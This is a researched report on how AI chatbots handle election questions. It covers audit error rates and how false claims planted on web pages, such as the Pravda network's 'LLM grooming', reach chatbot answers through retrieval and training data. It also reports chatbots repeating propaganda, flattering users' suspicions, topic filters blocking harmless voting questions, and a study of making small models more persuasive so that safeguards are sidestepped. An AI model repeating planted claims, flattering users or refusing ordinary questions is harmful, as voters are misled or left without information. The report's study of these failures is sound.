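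| States United, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates, six states | ChatGPT, Google AI | Any factual error | 7–8% |
| States United, early 2026 | Procedure and candidates, three states | ChatGPT, Google AI | Any factual error | 0% |
| Demos, March 2026 | Scottish election, three constituencies | Five services, including Replika | Factual error | 34% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections and related politics | Four chatbots | At least one factual error, judged by AI | 36% |
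| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Voting procedure, ten states | Six models | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Real voters' questions on logistics | Seven tools | Outdated or inaccurate | 14% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Voter guide for one address | Six chatbots | Wrong House district, where the guide named one | 22% |

Audits differ in several ways, so comparisons within a single audit give a better idea of how much each choice matters.

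Error rates depend heavily on what is counted. Counting incomplete answers raises the ISD study's English failure rate from 12% to 29%. In the IFPG study, counting only errors that could mislead a voter lowers the rate from 13.9% to 5.9%. The *Post*'s 22% falls to about 11% if the total includes the guides that named no district.

The subject of a question matters about as much. Forum AI found errors in 26% of answers on lasting topics and 44% on breaking news, according to Statement. A tool asked about this week's fighting or a local candidate may find only a few pages, some of them already out of date, whereas hundreds of official pages give the date of a general election, which is fixed by law. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, found a similar rate with questions about election conspiracy theories: one answer in three contained a factual error, although the chatbots rejected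 the theories themselves. Its vice president, Lawrence Norden, discussed the finding in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

With the same models and graders, the result was 7% in Georgia and 28% in Ohio, so auditing only Georgia would have given a reassuring result and auditing only Ohio an alarming one. The choice of tools can matter even more than the choice of places. In Scotland, the result was 9% for Grok and 46% for ChatGPT.

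The effect of an audit's date is the hardest to isolate, because only an audit that repeats the same questions can measure progress. States United's rates fell to zero within a few months, but the researchers had also changed the states and questions, and Google had changed the form of its answers. The two audits from October 2026 found many errors, but they set different tasks, so their results do not show that the tools had become worse since February.

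### The companies' replies and the models tested

Meta dismissed the 2024 test as "meaningless" because the experts had used an API. Its spokesperson Daniel Roberts said that Llama 2 was a model for developers, and that when the company tried the same questions on its public product, Meta AI, it mostly directed people to official information. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic noted that the election pop-up it introduced after the test would not appear through the API.

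This was a fair objection to using the results as error rates for consumer chatbots. The wrong answers could still harm voters, though, because other companies build apps on these models and voters may use the models without knowing it. The objection applies less to States United, whose researchers used the products directly. It still applies in part to the ISD study, which mostly used an API, although with web search on and the location set to the state in question. On general questions, Wang, Baumann and colleagues later found only a small average gap between APIs and apps.

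In 2026 the companies mostly disputed specific findings or pointed to their safeguards. Anthropic asked to see the data behind Forum AI's results and said it trained Claude to be even-handed, while the other three did not comment. OpenAI and Anthropic challenged parts of the IFPG findings, according to Bot Mutiny, while Microsoft and Meta gave general statements.

The *Post*'s questions had more visible effects. Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and paused Alexa's ability to create voter guides. OpenAI said it fixed problems when it learned of them, and Google said its systems checked AI Mode's claims against trusted data. Amazon and OpenAI appeared to change how their chatbots answered requests for voter guides after the journalists contacted them. As in the Bing Chat study, a retest with the same questions might therefore overstate the improvement.

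OpenAI and Anthropic also pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that their June test may have come too early to show the partnerships' full benefit. The *Post* published its results after both companies had announced the partnerships, and Schaul and Duncan still found significant errors. The partnerships may help more with registration deadlines than with listing every candidate on the ballot at a given address, but the *Post* did not test the two separately.

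GPT-4, Llama 2 and the other models tested in January 2024 are now several generations old. At least three of the six models in the ISD study also have successors, namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. These newer models could have lower error rates on the same questions, but they can still give Arizona's old signature deadline if their search returns an outdated page.

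## False claims from planted web pages and leading questions

Someone can publish a false claim on web pages for AI search tools to retrieve, or a user can include one in a question, often without knowing that it is false. Arizona's old signature deadline was a different kind of error, because it was once correct and nobody kept it online to mislead voters in 2026.

### How a planted page reaches an answer

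Planting a claim works best in a data void, a subject that few reliable pages cover. Suppose someone invents a story that a county clerk burned postal ballots and posts it on 40 websites. No newspaper has covered the story because the burning never happened. When a voter asks about it, the 40 pages match her words most closely, so they rank high and the tool passes their text to the model. The model may also treat the 40 copies as independent reports. A false claim about who won the last presidential election would do worse because thousands of reliable pages compete with it.

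A single web page may be enough to make AI assistants repeat a false claim. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal page and saw mainstream AI assistants repeat it as fact within a day.

The best-known case of bulk publishing is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, inferred that the operators were probably writing for AI models rather than people,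 and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

An AI tool can retrieve a planted page and use it in an answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it. Developers may also collect the page as training text for a future model, which could then repeat the page's claims without searching or citing anything.

### Why two studies of the Pravda network disagree

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, wording each claim three ways. The chatbots repeated the claim in a third of their answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no real response in 18%. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, and 5% of the answers supported a false claim.

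| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 (tested in April) |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malign | Neutral |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda page | 12% | 8% |

The two studies found Pravda links at fairly similar rates. Their results differ mainly in how often the chatbots accepted the false claim, and much of that difference probably comes from the questions used.

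NewsGuard asked, for example, why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The question assumes a ban that never happened, and six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, which makes "no" an easy answer. NewsGuard also tried to draw out misinformation in another third of its prompts, the "malign" ones. It did not publish separate results for each wording, so its audit can't show how often a neutral question led to a false answer.

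How often the chatbots linked to Pravda also depended on which claims they were asked about. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the academic study, shows that all 34 Pravda links came from five questions about obscure claims. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers about whether US laboratories were developing biological weapons in Armenia. The three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links in 96 answers. The study would have reported a rate of 0% if it had asked only about the well-known claims, and 21% if it had asked only about the obscure ones.

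NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a claim even if they warned the reader to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. Alyukov and colleagues also tested five of the same claims a month after NewsGuard's widely reported audit, when a search could already find the debunking.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda links better than grooming does. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Their results support this conclusion for retrieval, but the two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of pages will fill many data voids without targeting them. The researchers accept that a campaign could target data voids, but think Pravda copies content too indiscriminately to be doing so.

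Links also reveal little about what a chatbot learned in training. About two thirds of the false answers in the academic study came from Gemini, which never linked to Pravda. Those answers could have come from its training, from other websites or from a guess. In NewsGuard's audit, 151 answers repeated a claim, and at most 56 of them linked to the network. Since Pravda republishes other outlets' material, a chatbot could have found the same claim at its original source.

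Even a correct answer can give a planted page some credibility. Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, 10 presented its story as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified the site as a known source of disinformation.

### Later evidence on state propaganda

ISD's *Talking points* (2025) looked more broadly at Russian state sources, including the broadcaster RT and sites that intelligence agencies run covertly. Pablo Maristany de las Casas asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Russian state sources appeared in 18% of 300 answers, but only two links led to the Pravda network. An answer that cites these sources isn't necessarily false, since a chatbot may cite the Russian government to report its position.

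The share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for "malicious" ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion. Part of this rise may come from differences in subject rather than bias. One neutral question asked how European countries supported Ukrainian refugees, while its malicious counterpart asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks, a subject few reliable pages would cover.

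In July 2026, NewsGuard and the broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots on 15 newer false claims from Russia, China and Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). This is well above the 48% in the 2025 audit, but the new test had no malign prompts, so the higher figure doesn't show that chatbots have improved.

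NPR also compared the tools with ordinary search, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. By a comparable standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. NPR did grade strictly. It denied Meta AI credit for one answer that presented a false story as a magazine's reporting and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph, which many users would never reach.

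Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that in his research, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. This finding supports the data-void explanation with evidence from outside the Pravda dispute.

Evidence that planted pages affect answers through training data is still limited. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reported Pravda material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train models, and signs that models had absorbed some of it. However, the material's presence in the archive does not show how often it changes an answer.

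### Writing pages for AI tools

Campaigns can also try to influence AI answers without publishing anything false. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or rewriting web pages so that AI tools use them more in their answers. A party might reorganise its policy page under clear headings and explain how its plan differs from its rivals'.

Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *VoteGEO-Bench*, measured what such rewriting does for a party's visibility. They collected web pages from the 2024 US presidential election and Japan's 2026 lower-house election and grouped them by voter question, with about nine pages per question for the US and 63 for Japan. A language model then rewrote one page in a group to promote a chosen party. Three small models from OpenAI and Google answered the question from the original pages and again with the rewritten page in place:

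exposure gain = party's exposure after rewriting − its exposure before

One measure of exposure was the share of answers that mentioned the party. Another, "share of voice", divided the words in each sentence equally among the parties named there. If an answer has one 20-word sentence that names only the Democrats and another that names both main parties, the Democrats get 20 + 10 of the 40 words, or 75%.

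Clearer organisation and sharper contrasts with rivals worked best, while added quotations and changes of style did less. All the gains were small. Reorganising one page raised the Democrats' share of voice by 1.5 percentage points, from 54%, and the share of answers mentioning the smallest Japanese parties by 4.1 points, from 29%. Regenerating answers without rewriting any page could shift a model's average exposure by more than one point. Only half of the main comparisons remained statistically significant after a stricter correction for repeated questions. Telling a model that the voter was a Democrat or a Republican could have a much larger effect, with a gap of up to 11.6 points in the Democrats' share of voice.

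The researchers gave the models a fixed set of pages, so the results do not show whether rewriting a page helps it get into the search results, a step on which planted pages depend. They also changed only one page at a time, whereas a network like Pravda publishes thousands a day. Their measures count hostile mentions as well as friendly ones, so a gain in exposure may not help a party.

Parties could, however, influence the answers through their own websites. In the Japanese data, between 25% and 44% of the four AI tools' citations went to sites that their owners can rewrite at any time, such as those of parties and candidates.

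### Curated sources or the open web

A tool that retrieves only from a checked collection cannot pick up planted pages through search. Einarsson and colleagues tested this approach before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming EU accession talks. A public information service run by the University of Iceland had a Gemini-based system answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles by the service's own experts and once from the open web.

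Five experts reviewed many of the answers and their sources. They objected to at least one source in 35% of the web-search answers they reviewed, usually because they considered it untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the curated articles far less often, and only because the articles, which were from 2011 to 2013, were out of date. The system often had to decline questions about recent events when it used only these articles, while web search nearly always found something.

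Instructions to prefer good sources helped only a little. In a separate test, giving the model a list of trusted sites raised their share of its citations from 12% to 21%. Well-written answers were no more likely to have sound sources. The experts were judging sources, so the 35% does not measure how often answers were false. A curated collection would suit election rules only if someone updated it after every change in the law. Otherwise, voters would get errors like the one in Arizona.

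### When the question contains the claim

Curated sources don't solve leading questions, because the user supplies the falsehood. For example, a voter might ask why officials let noncitizens vote. A model designed to be helpful may give reasons without checking whether officials do this, especially since chatbots tend to agree with their users.

Researchers at the Brennan Center tested this tendency for *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that between February and August they asked popular chatbots about familiar falsehoods such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. They posed as people who sympathised with the theories and kept pressing after the first answer, but every chatbot disputed every theory.

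Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the report, told Hendrix that this surprised him. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with the suspicion, then presented evidence against it. That evidence was less dependable than the conclusion, as half of the responses contained a factual error or a bad citation. Many of the broken links pointed to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down. A suspicious voter who finds a dead link may trust the rebuttal less.

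In ISD's 2026 study of ten states, De la Fuente and colleagues got similar results with leading questions. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They endorsed it in only four of 300 English answers and seven of 300 Spanish ones. Most of the rest took no clear position. Meta's Muse Spark took no clear position in 22% of its English answers and Gemini in 18%, while no other model exceeded 4%.

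The large gap between English and Spanish answers about voting rules therefore almost disappeared, but Spanish speakers had fewer ways to check what they read. About one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with 3% of English ones, and 69% of Spanish answers directed the user to a reliable source, compared with 81% of English ones.

The models did best on specific fraud allegations from past elections, which journalists had already investigated. They did worse on broader concerns about voting machines, noncitizen voting and "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots. Only Grok refuted the claim in a question about ballot harvesting in North Carolina. An unclear answer can be reasonable when a broad concern is partly justified, but the coding scheme had no separate category for such answers.

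De la Fuente and colleagues call their results a "best-case scenario" because they asked each question only once and chose well-known controversies. The Brennan Center's results suggest that persistent questioning alone does not make chatbots accept false claims about such controversies. Chatbots have more trouble with new claims, as Stanford's researchers found when they added false details to questions about the day's news.

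Norden expects most election rumours to reuse old themes, which would help chatbots recognise them, but chatbots lack that help when the rumour is a new accusation against a particular candidate. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it.

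## When chatbots refuse, refer or recommend a candidate

A company can prevent some false election answers by having its tool refuse to answer or send the voter to an official website. With either approach, a voter who gets no answer may not look any further. Companies also have to decide what a tool should do when a voter asks whom to vote for.

### What companies build in

Companies can train a model to decline certain requests or rely on a separate filter, which *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* calls "active moderation". In July 2024, for example, Copilot responded to an election question with a stock message that it couldn't discuss the topic, and pointed to Bing's search results. A filter that blocks questions by topic also blocks harmless ones, such as when the polls close.

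Google relied on refusals more than its rivals did. In December 2023 it announced that it would restrict Gemini's answers about elections, and in 2024 it extended the restrictions to AI Overviews and other products. OpenAI (2024) preferred referrals. When Americans asked ChatGPT where or how to vote, it referred them to CanIVote.org under an arrangement with the National Association of Secretaries of State.

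By the 2026 midterms, both Google and OpenAI had moved towards answering with official data. Much of it comes from the nonprofit Democracy Works, which collects the locations of polling places, early voting sites and ballot drop-off points from state and local election offices (Democracy Works, *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026). *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced on 9 September that Google was adding this information to AI Overviews, the Gemini app and AI Mode, its conversational search. OpenAI had announced a similar arrangement in May. According to the 20 October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the data were live in ChatGPT in the United States, across languages and with links to official sources. Both companies also arranged to show vote counts from the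 Associated Press.

When someone asks Claude about voter registration or polling places, a banner links to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The banner sits outside the generated answer and does not correct it, so a voter could see a wrong deadline and a link to the right one on the same screen. States United recommends banners to other companies because they still work when the model makes a mistake or the company changes the format of its answers.

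Other companies had published less. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, June 2026) found no clear election policy at xAI, the maker of Grok, and no update from Microsoft since the previous election cycle. Perplexity's election information hub, set up in November 2024, was no longer active.

Anthropic also publishes test results. It gave its models 300 harmful election requests, such as writing misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or one lapse in 600. In another test of more than 600 prompts about the midterms, the two models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time.

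Neither test measured whether the answers were correct. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the six models in ISD's study of ten states, where only 64% of its English answers were accurate and complete. ISD asked different questions, but the result suggests that getting a model to search is easier than getting it to answer accurately and completely.

### How evenly the safeguards work

The fullest comparison of refusals is *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2024), which tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot on questions about that year's European Parliament and US presidential elections. Gemini answered only 2% of the election prompts, while ChatGPT answered nearly all of them. This part of the study used only 100 queries, typed by hand in five languages. Some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, including a claim that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

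A larger, automated test of Copilot used 100 questions in ten languages, each asked twice. Copilot's filter blocked 93% of the questions about the European election in English, 28% in Dutch and 23% in Greek. For the US election, the rate ranged from 96% in English to 20% in German.

The researchers also compared 20 questions that were almost identical except for the election they named. In Dutch, Copilot blocked 45% of the US versions and 25% of the European ones, so the filter was weaker for the election in which Dutch speakers could vote. Greek speakers got more answers than English speakers, but some of those answers may have been false. The study counted refusals, not errors, so it can't show whether Greek speakers were better served.

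The researchers discovered only by chance that Microsoft had weakened Copilot's safeguard in the languages where it had been strongest. When they repeated 50 of the questions three months later, the blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. This made the safeguard more consistent, with a rate of roughly 30% in all four languages they tried.

Referrals to states' official election sites are also uneven. In early 2026, States United recorded how often ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries mentioned these sites.

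| Tool and format | Questions about the nearest polling place | Other questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.2% | 33.6% | 39.4% |
| Google, written summary | 100% | 50% | 55.6% |
| Google, links only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The polling-place figures probably come from only 17 ChatGPT answers and nine Google summaries, but the difference is large. States United's explanation is that the tools didn't know the voter's address, so they could only send her to the state's lookup page. But they could give a registration deadline themselves, and often did so without saying where to check it. On questions about candidates, where the lists were most often incomplete, they almost never linked directly to a state election site. ChatGPT's answers about races for governor contained an average of 5.6 links to Wikipedia.

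The zeros in the last row date from a change Google made during the test. From about 2 February, many election searches returned a nine-word line introducing a list of links instead of a summary. The earlier summaries had averaged 224.5 words. The researchers' spot checks found that searches on other subjects still returned written summaries on the same days. Election summaries came back on some days in February and then disappeared again.

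The change may have been less harmful to voters than those zeros suggest. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, and in searches without a Google account about 1.6 of them led to state government sites. Official pages were often on the list, but there was no text explaining which link to trust. The researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, and its answer mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search easier to monetise. This is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a language model can produce a plausible reason without any information about the company's decision.

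In June, Bernard found that Google's default search still left out AI-generated text on elections, although Gemini and AI Mode now answered election questions. Google users could therefore get a list of links or a direct answer, depending on which tool they used.

### Refusing or risking a wrong answer

*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* argues that strict, consistent blocking is better than ChatGPT's near absence of blocking. The argument is strongest for requests to write propaganda, which the same filters also block, and weaker when a voter wants to know a deadline.

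Suppose 1,000 voters ask for the deadline to request a mail ballot, and the tool gets it wrong 12% of the time, the rate of outdated or inaccurate English answers in the ISD study. If it answers, 120 voters get a wrong deadline. If it refuses and links to the state's site, nobody gets a wrong deadline, but some voters won't follow the link. If more than 120 don't, refusing leaves more people without the right deadline than answering does.

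This comparison understates the harm of wrong answers, because a voter who gets no deadline knows she still has to find it. It also lacks data on how many people follow the link, which neither States United nor the moderation study measured.

Whether a chatbot should answer, refer or refuse also depends on the question. A tool that refuses to give the date of a general election withholds something it would almost always get right. For a polling place, a referral is better than a guess. Rules with exceptions or recent changes, such as Arizona's signature deadline, are harder. For these, an answer drawn from official data, with a link, should do better than a refusal or an answer given without that data. No audit has yet isolated the effect of the new data.

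### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

Before the UK's local elections in May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to doing so, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). Before the Dutch parliamentary election in October 2025, one in ten citizens planned to use one this way.

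StemWijzer and Kieskompas are well-established Dutch voting advice applications, websites that ask users about a series of policy statements and compare their answers with the parties' positions. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, used them as the benchmark for four chatbots in *AP warns* (2025). It built profiles of imaginary voters from the tools, gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and asked which parties fitted best. The chatbots had to name three parties for each of 1,500 profiles, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

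The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that, across all four chatbots, the PVV came first about 30% of the time and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%. The University of Amsterdam (2025) lists eight other parties that rarely or almost never appeared. If the profiles had been spread evenly over these ten parties, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together should have come first about 20% of the time.

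The chatbots mostly recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to left-leaning profiles and the PVV to right-leaning ones, according to Firstpost (2025). Averaging the left and right results might have shown little bias, even though voters near the centre got poor advice.

This measure is open to some dispute because the "best match" depends on how agreement is scored. Suppose a voter agrees with four statements. Party A agrees with two and opposes two, while Party B agrees with one and is neutral on three. Party A is the better match if only exact matches count, by two to one. But if neutrality is one step from agreement and opposition is two, Party B is the better match, because it is three steps from the voter and Party A is four.

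The difference in method can't excuse the worst results, because an exact match comes first under either method. The authority said the chatbots almost never named the centre-right CDA or certain other parties, even when a profile matched one of them exactly (AFP, carried by The Jakarta Post, 2025).

The authority did not establish the cause. The chatbots may have reduced each profile to "left" or "right" and then named the party most prominent on that side in their training text or search results. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, raised a similar concern about American elections, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably favour the more vocal candidates.

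The authority's representative, van der Burgt, told Euronews that chatbots should refuse to give voting advice, just as they already refuse to help with improvised weapons. Researchers also suggested that giving such advice could make a chatbot a "high-risk system" under EU AI Act rules then due to apply from August 2026. In November 2026, a year after the Dutch test, four of the five chatbots NPR tested still produced candidate lists.

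Velez is less willing to rule the tools out. He points out that most voters will not spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office, so the tools should be compared with what voters would otherwise do. A year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search, but he thinks the tools have become more accurate. He would prefer tools that use a curated, verified database of policy platforms. Researchers have built chatbots specifically for voting advice, including one that Semra Sevi and colleagues tested on nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35, according to Macdonald (2026).

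### Reporting a party's position

A verified database would remove one source of error, but the model would still have to report the database's contents. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested this step on its own. They took parties' explanations of their positions in the 2025 Dutch and German elections from the voting advice tools StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat. They gave a passage to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Qwen3.6 Flash and asked where the party stood. Then they changed the evidence in five ways: removing the passage, making it vague, adding a conflicting one, surrounding it with irrelevant text, and replacing it with an opposing party's position.

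Three other language models scored each answer on whether it was faithful to the evidence, free of the model's own slant, and no more certain than the evidence allowed. The German answers scored 97% when the passage was clear. Irrelevant text and swapped positions changed the score by no more than one percentage point. It fell to 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague, and 80% when two passages conflicted.

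GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time the passage was missing. Claude and Qwen usually said they had no evidence, but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers gave the party's real position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count them as failures because parties change their positions after a model's training ends, though many voters might find this harsh for Claude. When German passages conflicted, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in whichever came first. A voter whose tool had retrieved both an old and a new manifesto might then hear about only one of them.

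The models rarely showed slant, scoring about 98% on impartiality. Their main weakness on this measure was softening parties' language, especially that of the far-right AfD. In Germany, GPT-5.4 softened it less when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", which suggests that the names were partly responsible. However, the researchers had standardised the passages with a language model that tended to intensify the wording, so some of the softening may have brought the text closer to the party's original wording. The judges also agreed least on this question, and no human checked their verdicts.

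### What counts as neutral

Anthropic defines neutrality as equal treatment. Its test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposing sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, the two requests might be to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and to argue that it weakens it. A model does badly if it writes three solid paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

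By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. Anthropic has published the method and prompts, so others can check the scores.

According to Statement, Forum AI's 2026 test of news questions found instead that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts with a leftward slant and Grok with a rightward one. The two results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for and against a law on request, yet favour one side in its wording when someone simply asks what the law does. Forum AI's measure is closer to everyday use, but it requires deciding which wording is neutral, and people on the left and right will disagree about that. Paired requests avoid this problem by comparing a model only with itself.

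An answer that treats both sides equally can also be inaccurate. In the 2024 test by Angwin and colleagues, Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 presidential election "a complex political issue". The answer took no side, but it left out that several official reviews had upheld the result, and the testers treated it as misleading.

When a voter asks whom to support, a defensible answer would set out each candidate's position on the issues she names, link to each candidate's programme and leave the choice to her. The tool would have to list every candidate, which ChatGPT and Google's summaries often failed to do. This approach also doesn't settle whether the tool should name a best match if the voter insists. The Dutch authority would have it refuse, but Bernard points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model in their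 bias tests. A company that followed the authority's advice might therefore score worse on its own bias tests.

Using a single score also assumes that everyone gets the same answer. MIT researchers are studying how answers about political races vary between users, and told Hsu that it was too early for definitive conclusions about systemic bias or accuracy (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

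## Whether talking to a chatbot changes political views

A chatbot that recommends no party can still influence a voter through the facts it selects and the arguments it makes. Researchers measure this influence with randomised experiments. Most of the evidence comes from paid online surveys, so it is more useful for judging how a conversation can affect someone's views than for estimating how many votes chatbots change.

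### How the experiments work

Suppose 2,000 people rate their support for a new railway from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Half, chosen at random, then talk to a chatbot that argues for the railway, and the other half talk to one about gardening. Everyone rates the railway again right after the chat and again a month later.

| Average support | Before | Straight after | A month later |
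|---|---|---|---|
| Railway chatbot | 45 | 53 | 49 |
| Gardening chatbot | 45 | 47 | 47 |
| Difference | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Support rose by 8 points in the first group, but it also rose by 2 points among people who heard no argument, perhaps because of a news story. The chatbot's effect was therefore 6 points. A month later, the effect was 2 points, so a third of it had lasted.

A 6-point effect is an average change in people's ratings, which researchers often report in "percentage points". Everyone might have moved by 6 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 60 while the rest didn't move. It isn't the share of people who changed sides, because someone whose support for the railway rises from 20 to 26 out of 100 still opposes it.

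Some participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Having the control group chat about gardening doesn't fully solve this problem, because only the other group hears a case for the railway. The later survey helps, since people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for weeks.

### Three national elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues used this design before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the US experiment, 2,306 people first said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

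A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026). In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

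Roughly a third of the US effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies than candidates' personalities. They also moved opponents more than existing supporters.

Another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, also found double-digit effects. Voters probably had weaker opinions about this measure than about Trump and Harris, which would make them easier to persuade. The difference between the US presidential race and the Canadian and Polish elections is harder to explain, because Canadians and Poles were also choosing between prominent national politicians.

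Lin and colleagues also tested why the chatbots were persuasive, and found that a chatbot became much less persuasive when they prevented it from using facts. Most of the chatbots' factual claims were accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to be truthful. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people found the same pattern, so it doesn't depend only on the AI model the researchers used for fact-checking.

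### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest of these experiments covered British political issues instead of candidates. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and reported the results in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* at the same time as the *Nature* study. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. According to the team's 2025 preprint, participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and fewer than 4% dropped out after being assigned to a group.

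The average effect was 9.4 points. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. The researchers also changed the models and their instructions one at a time to see which changes increased persuasion.

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
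| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, openly available models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that even groups with little computing power could use such methods to build a persuasive chatbot and bypass the safeguards on the largest commercial models. However, their experiment used a version of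 GPT-4o to choose the replies.

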